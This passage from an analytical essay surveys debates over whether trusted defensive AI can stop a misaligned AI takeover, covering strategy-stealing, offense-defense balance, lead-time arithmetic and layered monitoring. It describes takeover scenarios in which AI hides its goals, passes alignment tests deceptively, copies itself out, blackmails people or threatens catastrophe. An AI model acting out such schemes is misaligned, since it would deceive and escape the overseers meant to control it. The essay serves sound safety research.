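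Finnveden thinks this comparison underrates the employees. A few non-profits complaining about OpenAI would achieve little, but the US government and most of civil society acting together would achieve a lot, and he thinks a whole company instructing its own AI is closer to the second case. Kokotajlo then grants that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted defensive technology. He had imagined that the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were afraid. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely to go to so much trouble, and says it is unclear how much it would help.

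Davidson's test also becomes less useful as the AI becomes more capable. Human experts can reveal that a model has left out an idea only if they can think of the idea themselves. The test is a real check on a system like Agent-1, but a superintelligence's most valuable contributions would be ideas that no expert could have produced, so the test would cover only the least important part of its work. Defenders would therefore do well to request as much as possible from early models and build it before much stronger ones arrive.

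### Armour and police

Buterin would put more of the effort into making the world hard to hurt, which he describes as armouring the sheep instead of hunting down the wolves. He disagrees with the view in some discussions of dangerous technology that one dominant power must watch everyone to catch the rare person who would use it to destroy civilisation. He thinks this can't work while several powers compete, since each would see the watcher as a threat. It may also be dangerous, because an AI that took over the surveillance system would gain a weapon. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discuss a similar idea called "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety without taking away people's freedom.

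Kokotajlo also prefers protecting targets to stopping attackers when both are possible, but he thinks that sometimes protection isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't make every citizen impossible to kill, and he thinks superintelligence is a similar problem. Less powerful AIs can perhaps be misaligned without disaster, he says, but the most powerful AIs at any given time must be aligned.

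If a supplier is suspect, it is safer to buy simple armour from it, such as filters, than a policing AI. An engineer can measure how many particles a filter catches or how much light a lamp emits, and the filter needs no access to anything else. A policing AI needs wide permissions and makes judgments that people can't easily check. Simple armour can therefore raise *D* even where fully trusted AI is scarce. It won't stop an army, however, and somebody still has to check more complicated armour, such as an immune treatment that nobody fully understands.

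### The strategy-stealing assumption

The debate about *AI 2027* covers attacks one at a time, and Demski's point about unforeseen methods applies to any such list. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more general argument that doesn't depend on listing attacks. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for, as with money, computers or land. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the very long run, whereas the AI may have had a definite goal from the start.

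"Stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no theft. The aligned AI finds good plans by using the same kind of reasoning as its opponent, without having to watch it, and gives the proceeds to its users.

Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control the other 99%. The humans can be treated as 99 groups with 1% each. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, all 100 parties have the same prospects and should expect equal shares, so humans together should end up with 99%.

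The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, *n* players each choose an action, and the game divides a total of 1 among them so that no share is negative. The game is symmetric, so players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that, for any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can secure at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the total on average if it knows how its opponents choose their actions. The proof uses the same strategy as the example. With *k* = 100, the coalition splits into 99 teams the size of the opposing team, and each team independently uses the opponents' method to choose its actions. All 100 teams are interchangeable, so each expects the same share, and the opponents can expect no more than a hundredth of the total.

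The guarantee weakens when the majority is small. If three players face two, the three can form only one team as large as their opponents' team, with one player left over. The theorem guarantees them half of the total, though they are 60% of the players. A commenter on Taylor's post showed that this guarantee can't be improved in general, because in some games a coalition of almost two-thirds of the players can get no more than half.

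An expected share of 1% could mean either that the AI ends up with a hundredth of everything or that it has a 1% chance of getting everything. In a winner-takes-all game, the symmetry argument gives each of the 100 teams a 1% chance of winning. The AI would then be below the takeover threshold, because a 1% chance is far from "likely to succeed".

Symmetry protects whoever has the majority, whether or not they are human. Taylor also constructs a game in which any majority can take nearly everything. Players name a number, and only those who match the majority's choice receive a share. The majority secretly agrees on one number out of a thousand, so outsiders have to guess. If misaligned AIs held most of the world's resources, roughly as in *AI 2027*, trusted AI could be in the outsiders' position. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepts that humans who had solved alignment, held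 99% of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep their share. He is less sure how they would get there, because in the futures that worry him most, people deploy unaligned AIs widely and those AIs acquire the majority.

Real competitors also differ from each other in ways that Taylor's players do not. She points out that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as location, so a defender can't just repeat an attacker's moves. It has to copy the attacker's method for turning its situation into a plan, and she doesn't think it's obvious how to do that.

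### Where the assumption fails

Christiano lists eleven ways strategy-stealing can fail and considers a failure to solve alignment the most important. If every smart AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one helps only people who want paperclips. This generalizes Demski's objection. The strategy-stealing assumption is about what people could do with AI they trust, so it can't show that they will have such AI.

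Several other failures arise because humans are easier to hurt than software. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people need, and humans can't threaten it in the same way. Humans are also vulnerable to persuasion. If an aligned AI does what its user wants, an enemy doesn't have to kill the user, because changing what the user wants is enough. People could protect themselves by going into cold storage or speaking to others only under strict controls, but most would hate to live like that. Some goals may also be easier to argue for than others, so a simple slogan could win converts that a subtle set of values would not.

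Buterin's filters and loyal analysers are meant to repair these weaknesses in ways people would accept. Clean indoor air makes a plague less useful as a threat, and a good analyser makes a conversation less risky. The two arguments are therefore stronger together. Christiano gives a reason to expect parity in gathering resources, and Buterin tries to remove the disadvantages of having a body and a changeable mind.

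Threats remain difficult to handle. If 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, the minority can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy what it already has. Christiano says he has no strong view on how serious the problem is but can imagine it being a big one. He worries less about recklessness, where some agents gain by taking risks with everyone's survival. AIs may also cooperate with one another more easily than humans do, because their goals are simpler to write down and combine. He thinks lotteries, votes and fair division of the proceeds would give human groups tolerable substitutes.

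People also want things other than long-run influence. If the AI invests all of its 1% and humans invest a tenth of their 99%, the AI supplies 1 unit out of 10.9, or about 9% of the total invested. Its expected share grows about ninefold, even though it has no superior skill. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could partly offset, for example by taxing savings.

Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on AI alignment, raised another problem with Christiano. An aligned AI is supposed to respect its users' wishes and leave them in control, but the users may not understand why a resource matters until it is too late. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. The human can see that the opponent is getting the better position, but the only remedy is to let a program of their own choose every move. Christiano answers that users who understand this argument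 would want their AI to gather whatever its competitors find useful, so the AI would be following their wishes by doing it. That seems right for money and computers, but it is less convincing where a plan depends on permissions that people would grant only if they understood the plan.

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close enough to use as a working approximation. He adds that a large human majority could do better than imitation by stopping a minority from doing harm.

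### How far the bar would rise

Strategy-stealing implies that defenders with enough resources don't need AI more capable than the attacker's, but it leaves open whether less capable AI would be enough. *An AI defense offense symmetry thesis*, a short post on LessWrong, proposes that to defend indefinitely, aligned AI needs broadly all the capabilities of the misaligned AI it faces. Similarly, police who investigate terrorists have to understand bombs, and security engineers know much the same things as hackers. If both claims held, the threshold would rise roughly in step with the best trusted AI, as in the earlier rule where θ(*D*) = *D* + 30.

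The post itself mentions an exception. Proving that a program has no flaws of a certain type is a different skill from finding and exploiting one. The team behind seL4, the small core of an operating system, used such proofs to rule out large classes of attack. Where such a defence is available, a weaker AI could help hold off a stronger one. Causing a pandemic and preventing one are also different tasks, though there the difference might favour the attacker.

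The two sides of the *AI 2027* debate are fairly close on whether defence could work. Kokotajlo agrees that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, and that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare quickly enough. He doubts that such a rival would exist or would be close enough behind the leader. Buterin says that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, and in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he explained why that might happen. A small lead stays proportionally the same if every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, but it widens if growth is faster than exponential. A single great discovery could put whoever owns it too far ahead to catch.

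Takeover can remain a serious danger even if defensive AI raises the bar. Suppose trusted defences lift the threshold from 50 to 65 while the strongest misaligned AI improves from 60 to 70. The attacker can still win even though the defences have worked. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9% in that interview, and he calls his arguments against *AI 2027* speculative. He still wants to slow superintelligence down, because ten years of preparation are safer than three and thirty are safer than ten. But he rejects the conclusion that people can do nothing except make sure the leading AI is benevolent. He thinks they can also raise the bar by spreading AI capabilities more widely and by not racing to create a single dominant power.

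Kokotajlo challenged him to test this by writing an alternative scenario of a few pages, running to 2035. The scenario would have to include which defences people start building now, where events depart from *AI 2027*, and how OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs then fail to take over despite having won their leaders' trust. Kokotajlo predicted that the timing would be a problem, because nobody could build the protective analysers before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

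*AI 2040* (2026), the next scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, directly addresses the shortage of time. It recommends, rather than forecasts, that the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is to slow research so that the world is ready when superintelligence comes. Buterin had also asked for more time, but Kokotajlo puts more of his hope in international regulation. He thinks it could work even though he believes attack generally beats defence where AI is concerned. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox (2026), the team gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

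## The case that defence fails even with aligned AI

Kokotajlo mainly worries that nobody will have a trustworthy AI by the time it matters. Other pessimists expect defenders to lose even if they have one. They accept that the takeover threshold, θ(*D*), depends on what defenders have, but they think it rises slowly, so that even a lot of defensive AI adds only a little safety.

Byrnes argued for this in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Seth Herd, who reached similar conclusions in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), notes that Byrnes focuses on completely ruthless attacks made early, before anyone has finished securing networks and institutions. The central example is an AI that triggers a full nuclear exchange.

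### Destroying and protecting

Defenders have to protect every city, water supply and military command system, while an attacker may need to get through only once. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin's *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it has often given attackers the advantage. If so, an AI somewhat weaker than the defenders' might still succeed by finding one target they had left unprotected.

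But a takeover requires more than destruction. An AI needs electricity, spare parts and people or robots to do repairs. A nuclear war that wrecked the power grid would probably destroy the attacker too, unless it already had enough robots to keep itself running. The ease of destruction therefore lowers the threshold for a catastrophe more than the threshold for a takeover. Threats narrow the gap, since an AI might gain control by threatening a war it would rather not fight. Herd also imagines an attacker that would accept having to rebuild civilisation from whatever survived, if that was the only way to act before a rival did.

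*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* gives a more general reason to distrust the claim that attack is easier: the balance depends on the attacker's goal, even when the weapons and terrain are the same. It defines the balance as the attacker's cost compared with the defender's. In its example, a country that wants half of a mountainous neighbour's land must spend three times as much as the neighbour spends on defence. If it wants all of the land, the costs are equal, because the neighbour's small population can't cover the whole country. Similarly, an AI that wants to black out a country faces a different balance from one that wants to run the country's power stations against resistance.

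The essay is hardly optimistic about defence, though. Later in the example, the first country builds impenetrable walls along its borders. Another neighbour has contagious biological weapons, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. A defence against one attacker can encourage another, so adding up the benefits of protective technologies may overstate how far they raise the threshold.

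Low past losses are also hard to interpret, since they may partly reflect people's reluctance to build what they can't protect. Tabarrok's *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023) drew the reply that people wouldn't have put so much of value on the internet if they couldn't mostly defend it.

### Trust

Byrnes also expects that people won't trust good AGIs enough to let them act. Suppose a defensive AI concludes overnight that a misaligned AI is running in a foreign data centre. If officials need two days to approve a response and the attack takes one, the defensive AI's ability to respond adds nothing to *D*, however strong that ability is.

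Banks authorise fraud-detection software in advance to block a card without asking anyone, because a mistaken block does little harm and is easy to reverse. Advance approval for cutting off a foreign data centre would be much harder to get. Withholding that approval may be wise, since the defensive AI might itself be misaligned.

In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Tom Davidson suggested a way to get help from AIs that people don't trust. He argued that if several misaligned AIs plot together, only one has to side with humans to expose the rest. Humans can offer that AI a reward backed by courts and contracts, he said, while the plotters' promises to one another are less credible because they are planning to break the law. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, replied that unaided humans could neither verify nor enforce a deal with a superintelligence, and that it would betray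 them once they were no longer useful to it.

Lukas Finnveden favours trying such deals but doesn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. Even if a credible offer of a large share of all future resources would work, he puts the chance of humans making one below 50%. Davidson answers that a few people could make the offer without everyone's consent, and that some AIs might settle for much less. Ruthenis's objection is persuasive for an AI far ahead of everyone. But a less capable AI informer could hand over evidence that people can check themselves, such as records of another AI trying to copy itself out of a laboratory.

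### Law and resources

Byrnes expects responsible people to be reluctant to use AGIs aggressively. Barten and Martin turn this into a legal argument. An AI that does what its owners intend acts on behalf of people whom a court can hold liable, so in practice it has to obey the law. An attacker can break into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. They compare the legal forms a defensive AI could take:

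- A security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few legal options beyond them.
- A police force has wider powers, but only on its own territory and only after someone breaks a law.
- An army can act abroad, within the laws of war, at the risk of starting or widening a war.
- A security service can act in secret, with a similar risk if anyone finds out.
- A "sovereign" AI, which performs the functions of a state or closely advises its leader, can do whatever the constitution allows.

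If an AI could take over by persuasion alone, without committing a crime, the police would have no grounds to stop it. An owner who has lost control of an AI will probably welcome help in stopping it, but private defenders would have no permission to interfere if the owner wanted the AI to take over or did not believe that it could.

These limits are real but less fixed than the argument implies. Legislatures can grant new powers, sometimes quickly in an emergency. Barten and Martin think looser rules might be hard to pass and could themselves threaten people. They also accept that lawful defenders have advantages, including money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. A government can order a company to switch off its servers, which an attacker could do only by deception or force.

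Byrnes also cites defenders' limited resources, which is a fairly weak reason on its own. Under the strategy-stealing assumption, defenders who controlled most of the world's computers could match an attacker without having unlimited resources. They would fall short if they spent only a little on defence, or if the attacker could steal what it lacked. Barten and Martin worry about theft. Aligned AIs can leave less for an attacker to earn by taking over lawful lines of business, but they can't take over criminal ones. An attacker also might not need to earn much.

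The resources devoted to defence, at least, can change. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as saying that using aligned AI for defence, including against rogue agents, will be "a primary focus" of the company's deployment efforts. This is a statement of intent that doesn't specify how much computing power the company will set aside.

### More AIs, more chances

Byrnes thinks good AGIs would also need to stop bad ones from coming into existence. Herd shows why this could matter even if engineers mostly solve alignment. He expects early AGIs to follow their owners' orders and the number of owners to grow. In his scenario, one owner eventually tells an AGI to hide, improve itself and take over. The AGI builds factories that can copy themselves, underground or away from Earth if necessary, and develops new weapons until it has one that will work. Better network security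 wouldn't help much against an attacker that stays off the networks until it is ready. Seizing power on an owner's orders is closer to a coup than to an AI takeover, but a misaligned AI could follow the same plan without orders.

Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1% chance per year of giving such an order. The chance that at least one owner gives it in a given year is about 9% with nine owners and 63% with 100. Herd compares his scenario to the nuclear standoff, which people have survived so far with only nine participants.

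The calculation counts attempts, not successes, and assumes the owners act independently. One of Herd's readers objected that more participants may mean more deterrence, because an aggressor would face an alliance of everyone else. Another said that each owner would learn from superhuman advice that a race to strike first leads to disaster. This would restrain a sensible owner, but not a reckless one or an AI acting for itself. A third doubted that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, and thought biotechnology came closest. Herd still thinks humanity could survive with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, though not indefinitely unless they find new ways to cooperate.

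### The remedies Byrnes thinks remain

Byrnes doesn't expect better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society to solve these problems. He sees three possible remedies, all drastic:

1. Somebody forcibly prevents everyone from building AGI.
2. A friendly AGI that doesn't accept human correction defends the world on its own judgement.
3. After an AGI causes a catastrophe, the survivors build an enormous defence system against all AGIs.

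The uncorrectable AGI would not have to wait for permission, so its defence would not depend on people trusting it. But if people hadn't agreed to this, it would itself be a takeover, even if the AGI meant well. The post-catastrophe defence might be politically easier, but enough people and industry would have to survive the first disaster to build it. Byrnes considers all of these measures unlikely because safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is difficult to build, responsible people would hesitate to use it this way, and an imperfect attempt could be disastrous.

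Herd uses the term "pivotal act" for stopping others from developing more AGIs. One of his readers pointed out that if whoever attacks first wins, the first well-intentioned owner of an AGI should be able to stop everyone else, and if that is too hard, a malicious attacker should find it hard too. Herd replied that a pivotal act might be possible but bloody, so decent people would put it off and the worst actor might move first. His reply is plausible, but it makes the case for pessimism depend more on defenders' unwillingness to use their capabilities than on attack being easy.

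*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* rejects the idea that one team with aligned AI should forcibly shut down every other AGI project. It calls the arguments for this flawed and says the intention harms institutions that adopt it. A rival that expects such a shutdown would also have reason to hurry or strike first.

### Two scenarios and three layers

Barten and Martin describe two possible takeovers. In one, companies and governments deploy a misaligned AI widely and come to depend on it. It hides its goals, gains influence over factories and other physical resources, and then launches a coordinated strike, perhaps with engineered diseases or many robots. In the other, which they call a "blitz", the attack begins in the laboratory during development or shortly afterwards. The AI may be superhuman at hacking but only about as good as people at long-term planning. It attacks power, finance and communications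 systems, blackmails people or seeks to have known pathogens made, and tries to consolidate its position in the chaos.

In a blitz, defenders may have little defensive AI in place, so the threshold is close to θ0, but the attacker is also weaker. If the strike comes late, defenders have had years to prepare, but some of the AI they count as part of *D* may be on the attacker's side.

Barten and Martin propose three overlapping layers of defence against both. The first protects particular fields, such as biology and computer networks. The second checks, monitors and regulates AI itself, and the third provides tools that help people understand a crisis and decide quickly. Barten and Martin illustrate the layers with a fictional AI, LogiCore-7, that passes its alignment tests while secretly wanting more control over its network. Once deployed, it hides copies of itself and breaks into warehouse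 control systems. Security software detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects how much computing power is going into the copies. Advisory AIs connect the two alerts, and human operators isolate the servers in time. The story shows how the layers fit together, but LogiCore-7 leaves many traces for defenders to find, and a fictional example isn't evidence of how often the layers would work.

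Their main reason for doubt is the claim that victory in one sufficient domain breaks the whole defence, which they call the single domain theorem. It is almost true by definition, and the hard part is knowing which domains are sufficient. In symbols, if each route to a takeover has its own threshold θ*i*(*D*), the overall threshold is the lowest of them:

θ(*D*) = min θ*i*(*D*)

Suppose three routes to takeover have capability thresholds of 50, 55 and 65, and defenders raise the second and third to 90. The overall threshold is still 50, because an attacker can take the first route.

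Most routes have several steps, and an attacker has to complete them all. In one of Barten and Martin's examples, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again. If these steps require capabilities of 40, 45, 50 and 35, the route requires 50, because that is the level of its hardest step. If defenders make the persuasion step harder, so that it requires 80, the whole route requires 80. Defenders therefore need to block only one step of each route, but they have to do so on every route, including those they haven't thought of. Overlapping layers of defence help a great deal with the known routes.

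In Barten and Martin's table, biology currently favours attackers strongly and cybersecurity favours them moderately. Mass persuasion may also favour attackers, while the balance for persuading individuals is unclear and the balance for physical defence depends on the circumstances. They call these assessments speculative and conclude that the overall balance is uncertain, so an existential threat could remain among many competing AIs even if alignment were solved. Someone could accept that conclusion and still believe that defensive AI considerably raises the capability threshold for takeover.

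Some readers complained that a language model seemed to have written much of the text, and that it was long and vague for the number of ideas in it. The essay discloses that it was written with AI and significant human work. The complaint about vagueness matters more than the one about style, because no checkable measurements support the estimates. Another reader, who otherwise welcomed the essay, thought its defences would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that could out-plan everyone, so they would add only months or years of safety.

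### A defence that nobody had built

Yudkowsky questions whether defences would exist at all. He challenged people who hope that gradual AI progress will always keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI to explain why nobody had already built an AI to counter AI-induced psychosis. In his comment on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, he added that even after Covid-19, nobody had shut down gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities, let alone invested massively in defences ahead of time.

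The harm he chose was already visible. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, describes a Reddit thread from late April 2025 in which a user wrote about a partner's grandiose delusions. The thread drew more than 1,500 replies, many with similar stories about friends and relatives. According to the page, the problem persisted despite AI companies' efforts.

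Researchers and developers did respond. Clegg (2025) describes one of the first empirical attempts to measure how readily different chatbots amplify delusions, in which the neurology registrar Josh Au Yeung and his colleagues used simulated conversations. In August 2025, *AI Induced Psychosis* (Hua, 2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-5 was a notable improvement over its older GPT-4o. Some of the remedy therefore arrived within months, as a less harmful chatbot rather than a separate protective one.

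This supports Yudkowsky's point about timing, because the measurements and the improvement came after the harm, and defenders can't rely on being able to learn from a takeover afterwards. But the example gives little evidence about whether a defence would work once built. It may also be an unusually hard case for the market, since a person with a delusion is unlikely to look for a product that disputes it, whereas banks and power companies know they have enemies and already pay for protection. The challenge does more damage to the view that defences will appear automatically than to views like Buterin's, that people should build them on purpose.

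### What would count against the pessimists

The arguments don't all apply to the same attackers, and different evidence would weaken each of them.

| Argument | When it applies | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction is easier than protection | Against any attacker, if destruction or the threat of it is enough | Defenders with an equal AI and an equal budget repeatedly keep essential services running in realistic exercises |
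| People won't let good AI act | Against any attacker, until institutions change | Governments authorise defensive AI in advance, and it acts quickly without serious mistakes |
| Only defenders obey the law | Against any lawbreaking attacker, until the law changes | Authorities in several countries lawfully stop a runaway AI within hours |
| Defenders lack resources | When they spend little on defence or the attacker can steal a lot | Extra computing power for defence steadily reduces the number of successful attacks |
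| Someone eventually succeeds | Over long periods with many independent AIs | Many owners have highly capable AI for years, and defenders contain every serious attempt early |
| One domain is enough | Against any attacker strong enough in that domain | Strong attackers keep failing at some step of every known route |
| Nobody builds defences in time | Until companies and governments plan ahead | A defence against a new AI danger is in wide use before the first serious harm |
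| The attacker finds methods nobody foresaw | Mainly against an attacker far ahead | Older trusted AIs regularly detect new attacks devised by more capable ones |

Evidence on the last row would be the hardest to interpret, because success against a slightly better attacker may not carry over to a much better one. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Eli Tyre asks how many extra drones an AI with a "smartness" of 100 would need to beat one with 150. In some contests a small advantage in intelligence might outweigh an enormous disadvantage in equipment, while in others the side with more equipment would reliably win. Tyre argues that the more real conflicts resemble the first kind, the stronger the case for a pre-emptive pivotal act.

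## How large a lead a misaligned AI would need

Tyre, in asking about drones, assumes that the gap in ability between two sides largely decides who wins. Kokotajlo and Buterin also give the gap great weight, but they disagree about how large a lead a misaligned AI would need to take over.

The lead alone can determine whether a takeover succeeds only if defensive AI raises the takeover threshold steeply. Under the earlier rule θ(*D*) = *D* + 30, an attacker has to be 30 points ahead of the defenders at every level of technology, so only the lead matters. Under the shallower rule θ(*D*) = 46 + *D*/5, an attacker with no lead can win once both sides are advanced enough. For example, if both sides are at 58, the threshold is 57.6 and the attacker passes it. Anyone who thinks people are safe as long as trusted AI keeps up is assuming something like the steeper rule.

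### From months to multiples

Forecasters usually give a lead in months, because release dates are easy to compare. But a month is worth more when progress is fast. Suppose capability is something countable, such as the length of the tasks an AI can finish, and that it doubles every *T* months. The defenders follow the same path *L* months later. The attacker has then been through *L*/*T* more doublings than they have, so it is ahead by a factor of

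2^(*L*/*T*)

The following values are an illustration, not a forecast:

| Doubling time | Factor with a 3-month lead | Factor with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 |
| 2 months | 2.8 | 8 |

The formula can also be used to calculate the lead time needed for a given capability ratio. If an attacker had to be four times as capable as the best trusted system, it would need a lead of two doublings. That is a year if capability doubles every six months, or four months if it doubles every two months.

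Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a real example, using data from METR, a research group that estimates the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about 4.4 months behind the best closed models, whose task length doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, the lag means the closed models could complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long, which matches the ratio Mozilla reports. If the best closed model could complete a 12-hour task, the best open one could complete a task of about seven hours.

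The formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, but in Mozilla's figures they don't. The open models' task length doubled every 3.9 months, and they would catch up in less than a year if both rates held, though other measurements show no sign of this. A factor of 1.74 in task length also doesn't translate into any particular chance of winning a conflict, so the formula is most useful for comparing leads at different speeds of progress.

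### Six months or several years

In the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that at the speed of progress he expects, a six-month lead is probably too big. He fears that aligned AIs that far behind would lose, perhaps because the misaligned AI thought of a strategy they had missed or found a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even during an intelligence explosion, when AIs do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply.

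Even then, at least one of those companies would need an aligned AI, which he thinks unlikely in a race. He expects the additional work of aligning an AI, often called the "alignment tax", to set a company back by more than three months. This delay matters because the relevant lead is over the best *trusted* system. Suppose a rival is one month behind and needs another four months to make its AI trustworthy, while the leader skips that work. The lead is then five months instead of one. With capability doubling every two months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 5.7 instead of 1.4.

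Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because building broad physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years. If the leading AI needed three years to build enough robots and factories, a trusted AI six months behind would reach the leader's starting level two and a half years before the leader finished building. Davidson concluded that people should worry much less about a world in which only one company solves alignment, and that they have a reason to oppose merging all the companies into one project, since that would leave no runner-up.

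His reply is strong against an attacker that needs its own industrial base, but much weaker against the laboratory "blitz" that Barten and Martin describe. If an AI could seize control in two months through hacking and blackmail, a defender six months behind would reach the attacker's starting level four months after the takeover was complete. Even a leader that has to build an industrial base keeps improving while it builds, so after three years it may still be six months ahead. If progress has sped up, those six months are a larger gap in capability than before. Defenders also need time to install their equipment.

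So the two men seem to disagree less about the lead than about the quickest workable route to a takeover. *AI 2027* is closer to Davidson's assumption than one might expect, since its AIs don't strike until mid-2030. They spend the preceding years building openly, with the approval of governments that trust them. A rival six months behind would have had plenty of time to object, but the scenario has no such rival, and its objections would have mattered only if someone had listened.

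### A decisive lead without a sudden jump

Kokotajlo had worked on the same problem several years earlier. People often told him that one project could gain a decisive advantage only through a sudden leap in capability, and that such leaps are rare. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that gradual progress could be enough. By a "soft takeoff" he meant roughly another Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He later restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage:

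1. For much of history, being 30 years ahead in technology was probably not enough to conquer the world.
2. During and after the Industrial Revolution, it plausibly was. The necessary lead seems to shrink as progress speeds up.
3. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead falls from 30 years to somewhere between three years and about four months.
4. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and one AI project could have one.
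5. There is a reasonable chance that the project would keep its lead for a few years.

Kokotajlo argued that leaks kept anyone from conquering the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies and competitors had decades to steal ideas and an entire economy to steal them from. An AI company might need to keep its ideas inside one building for only a few years or months.

The review then rejects the fifth step because Kokotajlo had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 100 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, the company is a year ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the same 100 ideas put it only about five weeks ahead, and it would need 1,000 to stay a year ahead.

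Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If each project relies only on its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead. If only a tenth of the leader's progress comes from its own discoveries and the rest from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that gradual, widely shared progress automatically works against a decisive advantage.

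He made an exception for concentrated research. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He pictured the corporation taking control of the government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than going to war with the United States. Usually, the corporation's own AIs would have taken control of it first.

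One reader asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". The formula above suggests the reader had a point. If capability doubles every ten months, a ten-month lead makes the leader twice as capable. If everything then runs ten times faster, the lead shrinks to one month, but capability also doubles every month, so the leader is still twice as capable. The correction therefore shows that leads will get shorter, but not that they will give the leader less of an advantage.

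However, a short lead gives the AI less time to use it. An AI that is twice as capable for a month may be able to break into many networks, but it couldn't build an army of robots in that time unless construction also sped up. Kokotajlo's correction and Davidson's point about infrastructure therefore together make a stronger case against slow, physical takeovers, but neither is much of an argument against fast ones that depend on software or persuasion.

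Another reader pointed out that technology might speed up while spying, theft and gossip stay at a human pace, which would make ideas easier to hoard. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but didn't know whether it would outweigh the automatic shortening of leads. He predicted only that a decisive advantage is "probably" more likely this time than in earlier periods of rapid change.

### Why everyone gains and the leader stays ahead

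Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given quality with less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this trend. More actors can afford a given capability (the access effect), and every actor gets more performance from the same budget (the performance effect). In the paper's model, the actor that invests most reaches a new capability first, and by the time others reach it, the leader has advanced further.

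In an invented example, a capability costs $800 million to train, one company can spend that much, and a second can spend $200 million. If the cost halves every year, the second company gets the capability after two years. By then, the first company's $800 million buys what would have cost $3.2 billion at the start. If the cost halved every three months instead, the second company would be only six months behind but would still have a quarter of the leader's resources, so here too a short lag can go with a large advantage.

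Capabilities spread quickly in practice. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware match the best AI within a year.

Being second is dangerous only if the leader is hostile. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes a case in which the leader's developer helped defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave early access to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Within about five months, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, a model with similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

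The gap gave defenders those five months to prepare. If Mythos Preview had been misaligned and working for itself, it would have had the same lead over defenders. Policies that widen the gap between the best AI and the rest therefore depend on the best AI being aligned, while policies that narrow it reduce the risk if it isn't.

### What the measured gaps are

Nobody has measured the lead of a misaligned AI over a trusted one. The closest available figures compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones.

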